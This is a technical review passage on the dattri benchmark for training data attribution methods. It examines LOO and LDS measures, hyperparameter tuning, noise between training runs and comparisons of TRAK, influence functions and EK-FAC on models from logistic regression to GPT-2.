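In the MAESTRO and Shakespeare settings, the test examples are music and text that the models generated. The task is to find which training data led to a model's own output, and a copyright dispute would depend on the same question.

The benchmark's most useful feature may be the trained models that come with it. LOO correlation on MNIST requires 5,000 training runs for the logistic regression and another 5,000 for the small network. These would take about a week even at a minute each, and dattri's developers have already done them. For LDS, they also trained 100 models per setting, each on a random half of the training data. The first 50 are for computing attribution scores and the last 50 for testing them, so no method is tested on the models used to compute its scores.

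Each of the first 50 models was trained on half of the data, so a method that uses only one of them also has to score about 2,500 examples that model wasn't trained on. In an ensemble of all 50, about 25 models trained on each example. This could explain some of the benefit of ensembles in the results.

With dattri's benchmark, other researchers can test a new method without training hundreds of models. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces one of the rival libraries from the speed tests, calls the benchmark "an excellent harness for methodological comparison at small scale". The limit to small scale matters because even GPT-2 is tiny next to the language models people use today.

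The library has gained a fourth measure since 2024, a brittleness test. Such a test generally involves removing the training examples that a method ranks highest for a prediction, retraining the model, and checking whether the prediction flips.

### Results on the small models

On the logistic regression, every method has a positive LOO correlation and LDS. Influence functions do best, whether they invert the Hessian explicitly, with conjugate gradients or with LiSSA. TRAK-10 and TRAK-50 match them, while TRAK-1 does worse. Theory predicts roughly this for a model with a convex loss. The exception is Arnoldi, which does worse than the other influence function methods, as one would expect given the directions it discards.

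Influence functions are the natural choice for a model like this. TRAK-10 offers no clear gain in accuracy and requires ten trained models.

On the small neural network, no method does well on LOO correlation, and LDS drops sharply for most methods. TRAK-50 has the highest LDS.

The 2024 paper gives these results mainly as charts, but a later test gives a figure for how low the LOO correlations are. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) tested a new method on the same network. The method continues training for a while with one example weighted slightly more, does the same with that example weighted slightly less, and compares the two models' outputs. They report an LOO correlation of 0.022 and an LDS of 0.49, and say that both match or exceed dattri's best published results. A correlation of 0.022 accounts for about one part in 2,000 of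 the variation in the actual changes. It may still contain some signal, because LOO correlation and LDS both rose steeply over roughly the first 200 steps of the extra training and then leveled off.

Deng and colleagues conclude that LOO isn't a good measure for non-linear models. A user indeed can't tell which method is best from a chart in which every method is close to zero.

But the low numbers could also mean that the methods can't predict what happens when someone removes a single example from a neural network's training data. For a user who wants that prediction, the problem would then be the methods, not the measure. The higher LDS values show only that the scores carry some information about large groups of examples.

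Later work suggests that a leave-one-out test can be informative for a non-linear model if the retraining is controlled tightly enough. In the GPT-2 test described earlier, where the best correlation was 0.845, Liu and colleagues turned off dropout and used higher-precision arithmetic so that tiny changes in loss would be detectable. But such a test measures an example's effect on one run, which may differ from its average effect over many runs.

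Most methods beat chance at finding mislabeled digits on both MNIST models, and some come close to a perfect AUC. On CIFAR-10 every method does much worse, and only TRAK stays above 0.5. This may be because ResNet-9 is large enough to memorize wrong labels. Once it has, the mislabeled images have low loss and small gradients, so they no longer stand out.

### Results on the larger models

Deng and colleagues (2024) report that only TRAK gets non-trivial results for Music Transformer, nanoGPT and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and that it needs an ensemble to do so. Part of its lead may therefore come from averaging many models rather than from its formula.

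The paper's claim that influence functions and their variants are computationally infeasible on these models is too broad. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA did run out of memory on ResNet-9, but the paper reports a running time for Arnoldi on that model. Arnoldi probably wouldn't be accurate there, given its weak results on the logistic regression, but it was feasible to run. EK-FAC wasn't in the library yet, so the 2024 results don't show how well a good influence function approximation would do at this scale.

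"Non-trivial" is also vague, but an independent rerun helps. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, ran four methods on the Music Transformer models supplied with dattri, using the library's default settings and no new training. Their LDS values matched the published ones to within 0.001.

To make these values easier to interpret, the third column of the table converts them into how often a method's scores would correctly predict which of two random halves of the training data leads to the higher output. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The conversion assumes that scores and outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution.

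| Method | LDS | Correct picks | Similarity between pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK-10 | 0.318 | 61% | 0.022 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 55% | 0.106 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.112 | 54% | 0.123 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.089 | 53% | 0.129 |

TRAK-10 is clearly ahead, with more than twice the LDS of TracIn. But the other three methods also score above zero, and on the logistic regression the 2024 paper counted any positive value as better than random. It is therefore more accurate to say that TRAK did best than that only TRAK worked. At 61%, even TRAK-10 falls far short of evidence that could settle a royalty claim.

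The close match shows that the published numbers and the released code agree. But Han and colleagues used the same trained models, so the match doesn't show whether newly trained models would give the same ranking.

They also looked for a way to judge methods without retraining, which produced the last column of the table. For each pair of generated pieces, they correlated the scores that a method gave to the 5,000 training segments, then averaged the absolute values over all pairs. A value near 1 means that the method attributes the output to the same training music whatever the model generates. This measure ranks the four methods in the same order as LDS, so it could be a useful substitute where retraining takes too much compute.

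The evidence for that is thin. In Han and colleagues' table, only two of their four measures rank the methods in the same order as LDS, although they state that all four do. One of the other two puts Grad-Dot ahead of TracIn. The paper also describes the rankings from TracIn and Grad-Dot as largely independent of the generated piece. That seems too strong, since the similarities are 0.106 and 0.129 and the collapsed cases in the audio experiments reach 0.99. A method that assigned scores at random would have an LDS of around zero, but its similarity of about 0.011 would be better than TRAK-10's.

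## How far the benchmark's ranking of methods can be trusted

The Music Transformer rerun reused dattri's models and default settings, so it would have repeated any flaws in them. A user choosing a method from the 2024 ranking needs other checks.

### Tuning

In the 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues report each method's best score from a small search over settings. They tried six regularization strengths for conjugate gradients, Arnoldi and the explicit inverse, and twelve combinations of settings for RPS. For LiSSA they varied only the batch size, and for TRAK only the projection dimension (512 or 2,048). They list no search for TracIn, Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos.

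Finding the best LDS requires retrained models. The benchmark supplies these, but someone applying an attribution method to their own model usually has none, and may get much worse results than the published ones.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the settings matter, which took about 100 hours on four A100 GPUs even though they reused some of dattri's checkpoints. For influence functions with conjugate gradients, raising the regularization strength $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The 2024 search included both values, so the published score for this method probably doesn't suffer from a bad choice, but a user who picked the lower value would get a much lower score.

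For TRAK, however, the 2024 paper lists no search over the regularization $\lambda$, and Wang and colleagues give the default as zero. TRAK's LDS sometimes falls as the projection grows, even though a larger projection should preserve more information about each gradient. Wang and colleagues traced this to regularization. With a projection to 8,192 dimensions, TRAK does poorly when $\lambda$ is low, but it does better than with smaller projections once $\lambda$ is tuned. A low $\lambda$ hurts here because the matrix that TRAK inverts has one row per projected dimension, but its rank can't exceed the number of training examples. With 5,000 training examples, a matrix with 8,192 rows has no inverse unless $\lambda$ is above zero.

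Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) show in *GRASS* how much tuning $\lambda$ matters. They ran ten-model TRAK on dattri's pretrained models, chose $\lambda$ from ten values using 10% of the test examples, and measured LDS on the other 90%.

| Projection dimension | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 | Music Transformer on MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.416 | 0.291 |
| 4,096 | 0.450 | 0.359 |
| 8,192 | 0.475 | 0.401 |

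Larger projections take longer to compute. On the Music Transformer, compressing the gradients took 101 seconds for 2,048 dimensions and 270 seconds for 8,192. GraSS, the compression method the paper introduces, drops most of the gradient's entries, then applies a sparse random projection to the rest. This cut the 270 seconds to under 3, but the LDS fell from 0.401 to about 0.34. On ResNet-9 the LDS fell less, from 0.475 to about 0.46.

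The 2024 paper probably understated how well TRAK can perform, which supports its top ranking. The size of its lead is less certain, because the paper doesn't list a search over TracIn's settings either, such as the choice of checkpoints and whether to normalize the gradients.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even for the same method on the same data. With the library's default settings, TRAK-10 had an LDS of 0.318 on the Music Transformer. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) got 0.458 with a projection of only 512 dimensions, using models they had trained for fewer epochs (passes through the data) than dattri's 20. Including those in the table, the scores for ten-model TRAK range from 0.29 to 0.46, a spread about as wide as the gap between TRAK-10 and TracIn in the rerun.

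The shorter training may well be the reason for the higher score. Wang and colleagues found that, for most methods, the number of epochs is one of the settings that affect the results most. They also found that more training can make the attribution worse, a result they leave as an open question. The best choice also differs between datasets. In one comparison, a checkpoint from epoch 5 was best for the small MNIST network, but the same choice did poorly for ResNet-9. A user therefore can't simply copy the settings that scored best on the benchmark.

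### Choosing regularization without retraining

For regularization, Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose a value from a single trained model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output on a test example, and let $F$ be the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $\nabla L(z_i)\nabla L(z_i)^\top$ over the training set. This matrix is another substitute for the Hessian that needs only first derivatives. They compute

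$$t_k = g^\top (F+\lambda I)^{-k} F g, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}.$$

The number $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is so large that differences in curvature barely matter, and the method then behaves like Grad-Dot. It falls when $\lambda$ is so small that the inverse magnifies a few very flat directions far more than the rest. The rule is to average $\xi$ over some test examples and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

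The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ improves a close relative of LDS whenever $\xi$ is below a threshold. That threshold depends on retrained models, so they use 0.5 instead, which they chose because it worked. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well because $\xi$ changes quickly in that range.

In tests across six settings, from logistic regression to the Music Transformer, the rule generally gave a much higher LDS than no regularization, and in many cases came close to the best value in the search. It also worked for TRAK, which the theory doesn't cover. A simpler alternative, setting $\lambda$ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of $F$, didn't work consistently. The rule doesn't help choose the projection dimension or the number of epochs.

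### Random variation between training runs

To compute LDS, dattri trains one model on each of 50 subsets of the training data. Retraining on the same subset with a different random seed would give a somewhat different output, so LDS partly depends on random variation that no method can predict.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much this lowers the scores. For one test example, let $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ be the variance caused by the random seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. (It has nothing to do with the regularization strength.) If each subset's output is an average over $R$ training runs, then

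$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda_{\text{noise}}/R}}.$$

Noise in the outputs shrinks their correlation with the attribution scores. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Because the noise is unrelated to the scores, it doesn't change the covariance, but it increases the outputs' standard deviation. This formula is for Pearson correlation. LDS uses Spearman correlation, which differed from it by at most about 0.02 in tests.

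Vary and colleagues estimated the noise in three settings by retraining thousands of models, including 12,000 copies of ResNet-9. The last two columns of the table give the share of the true correlation that remains despite this noise.

| Setting | $\lambda_{\text{noise}}$ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
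| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The two language models vary less between runs than ResNet-9, probably because they start from the same pretrained weights each time, while ResNet-9 starts from random weights. With one run per subset, the measured correlation for ResNet-9 is less than half of the true correlation.

dattri's own ResNet-9 setting may differ. It trains on 2,500 pictures of cats and dogs per subset, while Vary and colleagues used 25,000 pictures from ten classes and a different training recipe. If the noise ratio were 3.43 in dattri's setting too, even a method that predicted the average output perfectly would score only about 0.475. TRAK already reaches 0.475 there in Hu and colleagues' test, and it is surely not perfect, so the noise in dattri's setting is probably lower.

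The formula mostly supports trusting the ranking. The noise ratio depends on the retrained models and not on the attribution method, so noise shrinks every method's score on a given test example by the same factor. At a ratio of 3.43, true scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.29 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the gap is half as wide, so chance can more easily reverse the order when there are only 50 subsets.

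Averaging over test examples can change the ranking of methods, but only in unusual cases. Suppose one test image has no noise and another has a ratio of 8, which cuts its scores to a third. A method with true scores of 0.6 and 0.3 on the two images would average 0.35. A method with true scores of 0.3 and 0.8 would average only 0.28, even though its true average is higher (0.55 compared with 0.45).

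Deng and colleagues checked the uncertainty of their scores on the small MNIST network and on ResNet-9. They ran attribution on five models trained with different seeds, and separately tested one model against five independent sets of subsets. The error bars were small, except for methods with scores close to zero. But each of the five sets again had one training run per subset, so each score shrank by about the same amount, and the error bars don't reflect that shared error.

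To detect the shrinkage, someone would have to train a second model on each subset with a new seed. They could then estimate the noise from the differences within each pair and subtract it from the variance of the outputs before computing the correlation. In the ResNet-9 tests, this correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remains even after averaging 20 runs. For dattri, it would take 50 more training runs per setting, which seems worthwhile given how many people reuse the benchmark.

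Vary and colleagues also correct a bias from using a limited number of subsets. By their formula, using 50 subsets would underestimate a true LDS of 0.4 by less than 0.01.

The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model a method uses. The same kind of formula applies, with the ensemble size in place of $R$, so averaging over several models raises the LDS of any method with noisy scores. The 2024 paper reports ensembles of 10 and 50 models for TRAK but none for influence functions. A fairer comparison would use the same number of models for both.

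### Methods missing from the 2024 comparison

Of the four influence function versions in the 2024 tests, only Arnoldi ran on ResNet-9, so the results don't show that influence functions in general fail on larger models. Wang and colleagues later ran a version with the empirical Fisher matrix and random projection on both ResNet-9 and the Music Transformer. TRAK is close to an influence function, so the 2024 ranking is partly a comparison of different approximations of the same idea.

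The most important omission is EK-FAC, and the best evidence on it comes from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. *Bergson* reports the following scores, based on 400 retrained models and 50 test examples.

| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | splits training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant in each | 0.387 |
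| EK-FAC | influence function with layer-by-layer curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's score seems too high given the noise that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2. With that much noise, one run per subset would limit even a perfect prediction of the average output to a score of about 0.85. The likely explanation is that Bergson can hold the randomness fixed. Its training code can remove an example by setting its loss to zero, without changing the order of the data or the makeup of the batches. Like the leave-one-out test on GPT-2, this would measure effects on one particular run, which is what MAGIC computes, rather than an average over many runs.

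*MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that MAGIC's calculation overflows during pretraining runs of thousands of steps. Even when the scores are stabilized, retraining is the only way to check whether they predict the effect of removing data.

Vary and colleagues report a much higher LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on the same model and text, but their figure isn't directly comparable with Bergson's. It comes from an ensemble of ten models, averages five training runs per subset and covers 481 test examples. They also trained with batches of 8 texts, while Bergson used 64. By the noise formula, using one run instead of five would lower 0.464 only to about 0.41, so most of the difference must come from the ensemble and the other changes.

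Dattri users would most like to know how EK-FAC compares with TRAK on the same retrained models. Vary and colleagues ran both on their GPT-2 models, but give TRAK's scores only in charts. Zhang and colleagues report a score of about 0.17 for five-model TRAK on GPT-2, tested against dattri's retrained models. Hu and colleagues report 0.234 for LoGra, an influence function with compressed gradients, on models they fine-tuned themselves. EK-FAC's scores are higher than both, which makes it a serious rival to TRAK on this model. But EK-FAC's score nearly doubles from one setup to another, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

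dattri now includes EK-FAC, though Bergson's developers had to patch it before it would run on language models. With eight A100 GPUs, the largest model it could handle had 0.77 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for Bergson. dattri has neither MAGIC nor SOURCE, the two methods with the highest scores in the table. On the other hand, it was the only one of the three libraries in Bergson's comparison that comes with a packaged benchmark. Bergson's view that dattri suits comparison at small scale comes from a competitor, but it seems fair, since the 2024 ranking stops at 13.3 million parameters.

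### Useful scores from untrained models

Zhang and colleagues computed attribution scores on untrained networks with random weights, which ought to fail. They tested the scores against trained models, using logistic regression and the small network for MNIST and ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2. TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero and rose with ensemble size, as it does for trained models. TRAK also beat chance at finding mislabeled examples when 10% of 1,000 labels were wrong. Influence functions and TracIn did less well but still beat chance, and RPS was close to random.

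An untrained network has learned nothing about cats and dogs, but its gradients still depend on the image, the label and the architecture, so similar images tend to have similar gradients. Similar training images also tend to affect a prediction in similar ways. A method can therefore get a positive LDS without using anything the model learned, so the same method's LDS on an untrained network would be a better baseline than zero.

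The GPT-2 experiment in the same study differs because the model had already been pretrained and lacked only the fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. For the main task, data selection, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of training texts with the highest TRAK scores. Selecting texts with scores from the model before fine-tuning worked about as well as using scores from the fine-tuned model, and both beat random selection. The LDS was even slightly higher before fine-tuning, at 0.182 compared with 0.161. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to filter data before paying for a training run.

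The benchmark's ranking is less useful for explaining one particular model, because attribution scores from a different model can do almost as well on LDS as scores from the right one. For a full-size Music Transformer, scores from a version with half as many parameters reached an LDS of 0.448, compared with 0.458 for scores from the full-size architecture. The architecture does matter, though. For ResNet-9, scores from ResNet-18 reached only 0.10, compared with 0.32 for scores from ResNet-9 itself.

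Zhang and colleagues conclude that LDS can't measure how good an attribution is for a specific checkpoint. It tests predictions about the models that a training procedure tends to produce, while TracIn, for example, is meant to explain a single training run. LDS is the right test for deciding which data to use in the next run. In a dispute over what one released music model learned from a particular recording, it would be more relevant to repeat the original run with the same seed but without that recording.
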